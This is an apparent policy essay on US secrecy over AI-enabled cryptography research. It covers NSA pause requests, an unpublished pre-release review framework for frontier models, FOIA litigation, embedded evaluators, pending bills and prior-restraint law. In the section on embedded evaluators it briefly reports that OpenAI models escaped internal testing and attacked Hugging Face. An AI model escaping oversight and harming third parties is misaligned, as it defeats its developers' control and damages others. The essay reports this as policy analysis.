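On 2 December, the NSA, the White House cyber office and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, publicly announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The NSA separately told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, supported the call. A cryptographer told Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning was "quite rare".

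Reuters later summarised the announcement as a warning that one or more important protocols were weaker than believed, though the official wording was vaguer. The NSA's guidance lists several methods that operators should remove, including some used to secure websites and cryptocurrencies, but Matishak and Martin note that it does not say anyone has broken or weakened them. None of the methods had been approved for national security systems.

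### When the companies stopped

The companies had already paused much of this research by the time of the warning. Reuters reported on 6 December that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all stopped at the NSA's request (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Its two anonymous sources said Google's work came to a near standstill in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

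The date of OpenAI's pause is less certain. *The Information* reported on 30 November that the company had recently paused, and *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) puts the pause in November. VandeHei is unsure that every company complied.

The NSA's request is harder to date than the pauses. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked the two companies in the preceding weeks to stop. Wheatley writes that an order came only in the week of the public warning, but the pauses cannot have begun that week if Anthropic stopped in October.

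The companies and the government had been in talks since the summer. The simplest explanation for the conflicting dates is that the NSA approached the companies at different times and perhaps repeated the request before the announcement. Wheatley may instead have confused the date of the request with the date of the first press report. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) traces how the news came out in stages, with Google's pause emerging only on 6 December. The companies could settle the question by publishing their exact discovery timelines, but they have declined to do so.

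A pause in October would also fit with Anthropic publishing lattice research at the end of November, if the researchers had finished the work before the pause.

### Requests, proposals and rules

The NSA has shared proposed rules for future research with the companies. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would become formal requirements, which agency would enforce them, or how widely they would apply.

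| Measure | Status on 7 December 2026 | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in AI cryptography research | Request, reportedly followed | None needed to ask; probably a new law to compel |
| Further work only by a small team coordinating with the NSA | Request | None needed to ask; a contract could make it binding |
| Security clearances for sensitive work | Proposal | A contract or probably a new law |
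| First look for the NSA at significant findings | Proposal | An agreement, or a law that allows reporting duties |
| Limits on commercial users | Proposal; OpenAI and Anthropic are adding some themselves | Perhaps export law for foreigners; probably a new law for Americans |
| Post-quantum migration of federal systems | Binding on agencies | Executive Order 14412 |

The only binding rules apply to the government's own systems. President Trump's order, signed in June 2026, requires agencies to protect their most important systems with post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum digital signatures by 2031. They have until 2035 to finish the rest. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports a separate deadline of 1 January for national security systems.

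A company could legally refuse the request to pause, but it might hesitate. In June the Commerce Department had taken two of Anthropic's models offline with an export-licensing letter, and it kept the right to impose the licensing requirement again. No public evidence shows that officials mentioned this in October, though they would hardly have needed to. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models, and occasionally slows them, more than the public knows, so all three companies have reasons to stay on good terms with the agency.

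Turning the request into an order would be difficult under existing law. A patent secrecy order would need a patent application, and companies hiding their methods are unlikely to file one. An is-informed letter could restrict what foreigners receive, but it could not stop American employees from doing mathematics in an American office. A general ban on research or publication would probably need a statute like the one Inman failed to get, and courts would presume a ban on publication unconstitutional.

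The government normally requires security clearances of people who handle information it already controls. If a company does the research under a government contract or uses secret material from the NSA, officials can readily classify the results. The request for a small coordinated team is important because joint work might give the government grounds to classify findings that it otherwise could not.

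Withholding the methods may also have weakened the companies' position under export law, because the exemption for research meant for publication may no longer cover those methods. If the Commerce Department decided that a finding was controlled technology, Anthropic might need a licence to show it to its own foreign researchers.

A requirement to give the government a first look at results has the best chance of surviving in court, because a company can report a result and still be free to publish it. In 2023 President Biden issued an order requiring AI developers to report safety tests under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence. President Trump later revoked the order. A reporting duty would become much more restrictive if companies also had to wait for permission to publish. The NSA objected to receiving papers at the same time as journals under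 the 1981 scheme, which suggests that it would want some delay.

### The case for slowing down

Organisations need years to replace encryption. Many have to find every place where they use the old methods, and some will have to buy new hardware. If a company published a practical attack tomorrow, criminals and foreign intelligence services could use it long before most targets had replaced their encryption. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are well placed to migrate quickly, expect to need until the first half of 2027, although their critical systems will be ready sooner.

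Publishing the attack would also do little to speed up the repair. Someone who discovers an ordinary software flaw usually has to explain it before anyone can write a fix. In this case the replacement already exists, and a bank can install it without knowing how the old method fails. The bank needs to know that the danger is real and which systems to replace first.

The risk of theft is a reason to pause the research as well as hide its results, because an attacker cannot steal results that don't exist. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own advances. The companies have tightened security around their most capable models, but they largely police themselves.

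Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" on a podcast released on 6 December, and said that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models and manage an encryption crisis.

The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. New encryption cannot protect messages they have already copied, but the longer it takes for an attack on the old encryption to become available, the more of those secrets will be out of date. Adversaries will also collect more messages in that time if people keep using the old encryption, so keeping the attack secret is useful only if people switch quickly.

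### The case against

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." In their joint statement, the companies similarly cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI were therefore publicly defending this kind of research while reportedly observing a pause in it.

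Writing for the think tank ITIF, Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that restrictions could leave Americans more exposed, because people cannot fix weaknesses that nobody has found. Cryptographers trust a method only after many people have tried and failed to break it, so they would have less reason to trust it if fewer people were allowed to try.

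A clearance rule would also exclude some of the people best able to do the work. AI companies employ experts from many countries and would have to seek exemptions for them or assign the research to Americans. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. The June order against Anthropic briefly did something similar to the company's foreign employees. A permanent rule might drive such experts to competitors abroad, and they would take their knowledge of the work with them.

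Cryptographers' deepest objection is that the NSA both protects American communications and breaks into other people's, so a weakness in a widely used code is both a danger and an opportunity for it. If it saw research first, it could exploit a weakness for months before telling anyone. Soghoian said that outsiders never know whether the agency's offensive or defensive side is making the decisions.

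Cryptographers have reasons besides the Data Encryption Standard to be suspicious of the government. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted communications while giving government agencies a way to read them. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually abandoned the proposal. The government also tried to restrict exports of encryption software in the 1990s, which led the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to sue. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA had secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating keys to undermine it, and NIST then withdrew the algorithm.

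Some of the NSA's record is good. Its protective branch supported looser export rules in the late 1990s and quietly worked to make domestic communications more secure, according to *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). The warning of December 2026 is also evidence in the agency's favour, since the foreign targets the agency listens to can read the warning and change their codes too.

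It is unclear whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) calls this the question underlying the affair, and only people with access to classified information can answer it. If the agency had known for years, the companies' discoveries might have forced it to issue a warning it had chosen to withhold. If it had not known, its request for a first look is easier to understand, because that would bring it information it could not find alone.

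Soghoian also criticises how little the public has learned. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, issued a short statement on 3 December that identified no affected algorithms. He understands that the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy. People therefore relied on rumours, and bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value. Soghoian fears that a rushed migration could take down important systems. He wants officials to brief outside cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST, not the NSA, to speak for the government.

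The 1981 scheme partly addresses the problem of trust. Most members of its appeal committee were outside the NSA's control, and the agency had to explain its objections as far as it could. Reuters mentions neither safeguard in its account of the new proposals. An outside panel with security clearances could decide how long the NSA may withhold a finding from the public.

### The ninety-day estimate

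One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese AI models were only 90 days behind American ones. In the exposure model described earlier, a 90-day gap would make the rediscovery lag about three months, so secrecy would be worthwhile if it slowed the defence by less than that.

Keeping the attack methods secret would probably shorten the time people are exposed. Most organisations can replace the old encryption without understanding the attack, so secrecy should not delay them much. If a migration would take 30 months with everything published, secrecy could slow it by up to 10% and still leave people exposed for less time.

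Hiding which algorithms are affected is harder to justify. A hospital with hundreds of systems needs to know which to replace first, and an executive may not pay for an emergency that officials will not describe. Either problem could easily cause a three-month delay. Naming an algorithm would help attackers narrow their search, but they already have much of that help because the NSA has published a list of methods to remove. The government could at least privately tell operators of hospitals, banks and power grids which algorithms are affected.

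Even if secrecy passes the test, it covers only a small part of the time defenders need. The next table shows two hypothetical cases: a rival needs three months from early December 2026, or seven months, the upper end of the July estimate for open-weight models mentioned earlier. In both cases, each group is assumed to finish at the end of the period allowed.

| Systems | Months until migration ends | Months exposed, three-month lag | Months exposed, seven-month lag |
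|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's own, by June 2027 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Most important federal systems, key exchange, by end of 2030 | 49 | 46 | 42 |
| All federal systems, by end of 2035 | 109 | 106 | 102 |

Moving the 2030 deadline one year earlier would cut exposure by 12 months, four times as much as a three-month lag would. The faster timetable that NIST has promised could therefore do much more good than keeping the methods secret.

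The lag is uncertain. The 90-day figure comes from an anonymous source citing unnamed estimates, and it concerns the general ability of Chinese models, not the time they would need to find these particular weaknesses. They might need longer if the search takes exceptional computing power or help from leading experts. But the government has now told every rival that AI can find such weaknesses, which is itself an idea hazard, and anyone who stole the findings would not need to search.

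The pause in research needs a separate justification, because it delays discoveries by American companies without delaying anyone else's. If Anthropic lost a day of its lead for each day of the pause, two months would use up two-thirds of a 90-day lead in this field. The real loss is probably smaller, since the company can resume with better models than it had in October. Still, these figures make a pause of a few weeks to improve security much easier to defend than one with no end date.

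The pause may also hold back work that the migration depends on. Governments and companies are about to move the world's communications to post-quantum standards, and Anthropic's lattice research was a test of the mathematics behind them. It would be better to find a serious flaw in that mathematics before the move than after it. The NSA could limit this harm by asking companies to stop only their work on attacks against the old methods, but Reuters' sources describe a virtual standstill at the leading American firms.

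## Unpublished rules for releasing AI models

The NSA, which made requests about cryptographic research results, also has a leading role in a government programme to examine AI models before their developers release them. President Trump ordered the programme in June 2026, and officials finished its rules by August. They showed the rules to selected companies but have refused to publish them, so outsiders cannot check whether the standard is sensible or whether the government applies it fairly.

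### Executive Order 14409

The president signed the order on 2 June, and the Federal Register published its text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to do two things.

A "classified benchmarking process" was to measure how good AI models are at hacking and related work, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting CISA and White House officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to learn how its model scored.

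The other was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to confidentiality and security rules. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early so they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

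Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to the trusted partners, who get it before the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model first, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. Press accounts often describe the 30 days as ending when the public gets the model.

It is also unclear who else may test a model while the government is testing it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that is suing to obtain the framework, interprets the order in its *Complaint* (2026) as giving the government exclusive access. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its release in June, and an exclusive period would at least delay such work.

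Under the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This limits only what officials can do under that section. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including export control, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days after the president signed the order. Section 5 also bars anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer who believes that officials have made the voluntary review compulsory cannot sue them for breaching the order.

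### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

Officials began restricting releases before the framework existed. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios, the government had not previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability, a comparison with the Anthropic model that the Commerce Department had restricted two weeks earlier.

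OpenAI released the model to the partners the next day. The strongest version, Sol, had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but had not built a complete working attack by itself under the conditions tested. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below the "critical" level on its own cyber risk scale in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It added that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model, which is a fair argument for a cautious release. But it did not want government control of access to become the long-term default, because such control kept the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else.

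Accounts of the government's role differed. OpenAI wrote that the partners' participation had been "shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 partners, and that OpenAI had not expected to need approval for each customer. On 7 July, after more testing by the Commerce Department's CAISI, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead. OpenAI made the model public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official denied the source's account: "No such permission is required or granted."

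The official was right about the law, since the government had identified no rule that obliged OpenAI to wait. But the Commerce Department had just taken a competitor's models offline, so for OpenAI the request was little different from a requirement, and the company accepted terms it had publicly criticised.

Thirteen days is a modest delay, and the extra testing may have been worth it, but outsiders cannot judge because they do not know what CAISI tested or found. In June, the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) cited reports that officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports are right, the government stopped publishing the most obvious evidence for its caution just as it began asking companies to delay releases.

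### What companies saw in August

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was finished by the deadline. The executive order had classified the benchmarking process but not the framework, so many people expected to read it. But the official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

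The next day officials went through the framework with invited companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. Nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the final version, according to Axios, so even the companies that expect to follow it are working largely from memory.

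The public knows about the framework's contents from people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios that a covered model is a closed one with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. One source later joked that the government was telling companies they would know a frontier model when they were making one.

The reported definition also seems broader than the order it is based on. The order provides for testing only cyber capabilities, while "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons or military planning. Whether the rules cover a model that is excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking could depend on which wording applies.

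Some of the reported safeguards are sensible. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log their access in detail. Officials from several agencies would take part. Companies should submit models close to their final form, which makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems.

The framework leaves out open models, which is odd because review before release would be most useful for models that nobody can recall after a mistake. Officials may have considered arguments against including them, such as the delay for many small developers. A day after the meeting, the Daily Signal reported that the administration might extend the framework to open models. If it does, developers who weren't at the meeting may learn of the change only through another leak.

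Sources also told Axios that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents their models cause before release. People who follow AI policy could criticise these omissions in August and September only because some of those present had talked to reporters.

### Thirty records, sixty pages

On 7 August Protect Democracy requested the framework from ONCD, the science office, the Treasury and the export-control bureau under the Freedom of Information Act (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). The group sued on 1 September to speed up the response, arguing that the information would be out of date within weeks because companies kept sending new models through the review.

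Protect Democracy said it was not seeking classified information, and it excluded the benchmarks and coverage thresholds from its request. In mid-September it narrowed the request further, to the text of the framework, the documents identifying trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme, and the terms for companies that join the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this narrowing as an agreement between the two sides.

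ONCD replied for all four agencies on 30 October. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all in full. Its letter came with a Vaughn index, the list an agency produces in such a lawsuit to describe each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the letter and the index.

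| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

ONCD gave these grounds:

- Exemption 1 protects classified national security information. ONCD asserted that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".
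- Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps confidential. ONCD cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to tell the government about cyber threats.
- Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. ONCD explained that it had derived the names of the trusted partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence for national security purposes.
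- Exemption 5 protects internal government communications. ONCD invoked the privileges for presidential communications, for deliberation before a decision, and for legal advice.

The Act requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. ONCD says none of the 60 pages contains such a part. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

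The refusal still disclosed some details of the messages about trusted partners. They cover exactly twelve weeks, and officials sent more than two a week on average. The earliest dates from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. According to Bot Mutiny, the index describes the messages as identifying partners "cleared for pre-release access". This is hard to reconcile with the White House official's statement in July that companies neither needed nor received permission. The official may have been speaking only of general release, but the government was clearing customers by name for early access.

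### The objection to secret law

Protect Democracy calls the result a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Its complaint is that people normally check those who hold power by comparing what they did with what the rules required, and nobody can do that if the rules are unpublished.

Companies need to know the rules to plan their releases. A developer that cannot tell whether its next model will be covered doesn't know whether to allow an extra month or more before launch. A laboratory that officials did not invite to the August meeting knows even less. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that, according to people in the industry, such firms may decline to take part because they know too little about what they would be joining. Secrecy could therefore make a voluntary programme fail by discouraging firms from joining.

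The choice of trusted partners raises a sharper problem, because early access is valuable. Suppose two companies sell competing security software and only one receives a new model a month early. That company can find and fix flaws in its product before attackers or competitors have the model. The other company cannot tell whether it failed a security check or displeased an official, and its customers don't know that they have weaker protection. Protect Democracy adds that independent and open-source developers seem to have no way to become trusted partners, although much of the world's software depends on their code.

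No public evidence shows that officials have chosen partners for political reasons, but the Pentagon's unlawful retaliation against Anthropic gives people grounds to ask. An administration that picks partners purely on security grounds would benefit from disclosing its criteria, because outsiders currently cannot tell honest choices from corrupt ones.

Members of Congress are no better able to judge whether the programme works. They would need to know how many models officials reviewed, what problems they found, whether developers fixed them, and how long release took. They would also need to know the programme's legal basis, which the administration has not named. Semafor reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had urged the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI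 Framework* (2026) warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

The White House's framework is voluntary, which would be a good reason not to call it law, secret or otherwise, if refusing carried no risk. But Kessler's testimony in July implied that a company that refused might face export controls. Officials can also leave a company off the partner list, which it did not volunteer for. For that company, the selection criteria work like law whatever their formal status.

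### Weighing the exemptions

Sources defended the secrecy to the Daily Signal by citing national security and the fact that the framework is still evolving. The second reason is weak, because agencies often amend published rules and can date each version so that readers know which one they have. Publication is arguably more important for an evolving framework than for a fixed one, since a company that remembers the August version may be following a rule that no longer applies.

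The national security argument deserves more attention. A foreign government could learn from a published threshold which abilities worry the NSA, and developers could be tempted to aim just below it. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that this is a reason to protect the benchmark, but added, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works."

Protect Democracy made the same distinction in its request and did not ask for the threshold. The danger of publishing the threshold therefore cannot justify withholding seven pages that mainly describe a procedure. ONCD could black out any score or test name in the framework. If Axios' sources are right that "state-of-the-art" has no clear definition, the text may not contain a threshold for an adversary to exploit.

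The security arrangements are better candidates for redaction. For up to 30 days the government may hold a model that no one else outside the company has, which would make its storage site a target for foreign spies. A description of the building, the network or the access controls could help them. That risk might justify withholding a page or two, but not the rules on how a company applies for review, which office answers, or what happens if the company and the government disagree.

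Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, yet in August a White House official implied that the framework was unclassified, and officials presented it to company staff. The official may have been speaking loosely, or the government may have classified the framework later. American rules allow a senior official to classify a document after someone has requested it, provided that the government has not already released it. But classifying the framework after the request would raise suspicion that the lawsuit prompted the decision. Judges usually defer to a plausible claim of danger to national security, so ONCD might win on this ground even if its policy reasons are poor.

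Exemption 3 seems a worse fit for the framework. The 2015 Act protects cyber threat warnings and defensive measures that companies share with the government, but the government wrote the framework and showed it to companies.

The claim under Exemption 5 has a similar weakness. The deliberative process privilege covers advice given before a decision, and the White House itself described the framework dated 31 July as complete. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to let the exemption hide documents that embody an agency's working law. The presidential communications privilege can cover final documents, but the August meeting weakens that claim too. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on global development, partly because officials had circulated it well beyond the president's close advisers. The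 White House went further with the AI framework and showed it to people outside the government.

The exemption suits the draft executive order much better. The draft dates from nine days before the president signed the final version, and it reportedly includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Officials need to get legal advice in private. But ONCD cited this draft as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The government could protect its lawyers' advice and still state in one sentence which statute it relies on. The patent office, the FBI and the export-control bureau all state the statute they rely on for their own secret orders.

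ONCD has its strongest claim to withhold the remaining 28 messages, which are about trusted partners. A company's customer list is valuable to its competitors, and the Supreme Court has interpreted Exemption 4 broadly since 2019. There is also a security reason to withhold the names, because an attacker who wants an unreleased model might find it easier to break into a small partner than into OpenAI.

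But the reply justifies hiding only the partners' names, not how many there are, which industries they belong to, what security they must have, or how many organisations officials rejected. Outsiders could use those facts to look for favouritism, such as a rule that only one bank could satisfy. Officials could also ask each partner for permission to publish its name. Some would refuse, but a security company might be glad to advertise that the government trusts it.

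### Evaluators inside the companies

While the government kept its rules private, two AI companies allowed more outside inspection. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. The company compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

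OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms show that ONCD need not choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. An unreleased model contains far more dangerous detail than a seven-page procedure, yet both companies accept that outsiders can examine their models and report on them with some passages removed. In August, for example, METR and Redwood Research published an analysis of the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI models had carried out after escaping from internal testing. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents involved, according to Protect Democracy's complaint, and published their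 analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report.

METR's position is weaker than a bank examiner's, however. An examiner works for a regulator that has legal powers and that the bank cannot replace, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Unless someone independent can see the removed passages, the company also decides in practice how broadly to use its right to redact. It would help if evaluators stated publicly how many passages the company removed and whether they objected, because this would expose an abuse without revealing the contents.

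Embedded evaluators also observe the company, not the government. They may discover that a model is dangerous or that the company ignored a warning, but they have no comparable view of the NSA's tests. They therefore cannot tell whether the NSA held two developers to the same standard or why it cleared one customer and not another. The government would have to let examiners into its own process to answer those questions.

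### Three bills before Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to replace the private arrangement with legislation, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

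| Proposal | Sponsor | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies |

The MONITOR Act would create a requirement for permission, which Executive Order 14409 disclaims. Its formal requirements would burden developers much more than the August framework, but a company might still prefer it, because a licensing law has to define who needs a licence and who decides, and a refusal is an official act that the company can dispute. OpenAI had none of these protections in June. However, every covered model would have to wait for approval, including the harmless ones, and an overworked or overcautious regulator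 could delay them for longer than 13 days.

The FRONTIER Act's lack of binding standards could reproduce part of the present problem. If a regulator can block a model as dangerous but no such standard defines the danger, developers would still have to guess which models it would block, although the regulator would be a public body whose powers anyone could read.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank examination because it would place evaluators inside the companies by law rather than by invitation. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would be harder for a company to dismiss government evaluators or redact their work than it is with METR's staff. But government evaluators would report to the same government that now withholds its framework,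 so the public might learn less from them than it does from METR. Using both kinds of evaluator would work better than using either alone. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, while developers now release new models every few weeks or months.

All three proposals put the new regulator in the department that sent Anthropic its export letter in June. According to reports Senator Budd raised, that department may also have stopped its own testing centre from publishing. Housing the regulator there makes sense because the department already employs the testers, but it also makes outside checks more important. The Inspector General's audits of national security letters offer a model. An inspector with clearance could compare a sample of AI reviews with the classified threshold, look at which partners officials accepted and rejected, and publish the number of unexplained differences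 without revealing the threshold or any customer's name.

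## Challenging a secret order in court

Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, a developer could challenge a formal refusal in court. People the government silences today have strong constitutional arguments, but they often cannot get a court to rule on them. In several of the disputes described above, officials lifted the order or granted permission before an appeals court could decide whether they had the power to impose the restriction.

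### What the government must prove

Courts dislike prior restraints, which block speech before it reaches the public, more than punishments for speech. Punishment comes after publication, when a jury can see what someone published and what harm it did. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut down newspapers as public nuisances. The Court allowed for a few exceptions, such as a wartime ban on printing the sailing dates of troopships.

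The modern test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government tried to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled that the government had not met its heavy burden. Lawyers now use the wording from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion, under which the government must show that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

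Most hazardous research would not meet this standard. A reader has to understand a paper, build something from it and then use it, and may fail at any of these steps, so the damage is uncertain and seldom direct or immediate. The Ninth Circuit applied a much looser test to gag orders on national security letters, requiring only a reasonable likelihood of harm.

Stamping a document "secret" does not by itself stop a newspaper from printing it. As Mark and Scher point out, the restraint in the Pentagon Papers case began only when the government asked a court to enforce the secrecy.

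### The hydrogen bomb article

The government has won such an order over technical information at least once, against *The Progressive* in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. The magazine planned to print his article under the title "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It".

Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war, and that people must be alive to enjoy free speech. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly allows injunctions. The government had no such statute to rely on in the Pentagon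 Papers case.

Warren relied on the severity of the harm rather than its certainty. That is a defensible way to handle a small chance of catastrophe, but Stewart's test, with its word "surely", requires certainty. If other judges followed Warren, the government could justify a ban on almost any research by describing a bad enough outcome.

Secrecy also hampered the defence. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances to read the government's secret evidence, but could not discuss it with their clients. Morland and the editors refused clearances because the conditions would have prevented them from publishing.

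The injunction bound only the magazine and the people working with it. On 16 September the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher who had worked out much the same information. The government abandoned its case the next day, shortly after the appeals court heard arguments, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. The injunction had delayed it by about six months. The case ended before the appeals court ruled on the "born secret" doctrine, and a district judge's decision does not bind other courts.

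### Bernstein's encryption program

As a graduate student at Berkeley in the early 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with an explanatory paper. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence because the rules listed encryption software as a munition. He sued and, according to Mark and Scher, argued that he was not free to teach the method, present it at conferences or discuss it online.

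In 1996, a district judge in California agreed with Bernstein, holding that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint. The government then moved most encryption software to the Commerce Department's export rules, and Bernstein challenged those too. In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him by two votes to one. It objected that officials had too much discretion to refuse a licence, that not every decision had a firm deadline, and that courts supervised the officials too little.

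The ruling was narrow. It protected source code because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas to one another. The panel said that much other software is probably not expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code, the version that computers run.

Even this narrow ruling is not binding today, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it later in 1999 when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and a district judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. Mark and Scher attribute the lack of a precedent to the government's withdrawing the case before it reached the Supreme Court, but the Ninth Circuit had already withdrawn the opinion.

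Other appeals courts have since accepted part of Bernstein's argument. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. The following year, the Second Circuit upheld an order barring a website from posting a program to unlock DVDs. A researcher who publishes working code therefore has some protection, but less than the author of an ordinary article.

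### How the rules might apply to AI

Mark and Scher applied these cases to two possible policies: classifying dangerous AI research, and requiring a licence before a developer releases a powerful model. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms people write to train models, because engineers read and discuss them, but probably does not protect a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect. But the panel left that question open, so their conclusion about weights is less secure than they suggest.

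Mark and Scher consider research classification a classic prior restraint, because it would forbid people to publish their own ideas. The government would then have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard. It could cite Hiroshima to defend nuclear secrecy, but in September 2025 Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration that AI could be destructive. The government now has better evidence, including the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. But it would still have to connect such harm to the paper it wanted to suppress, and an attack by a finished model does not prove that publishing a training method would surely cause another.

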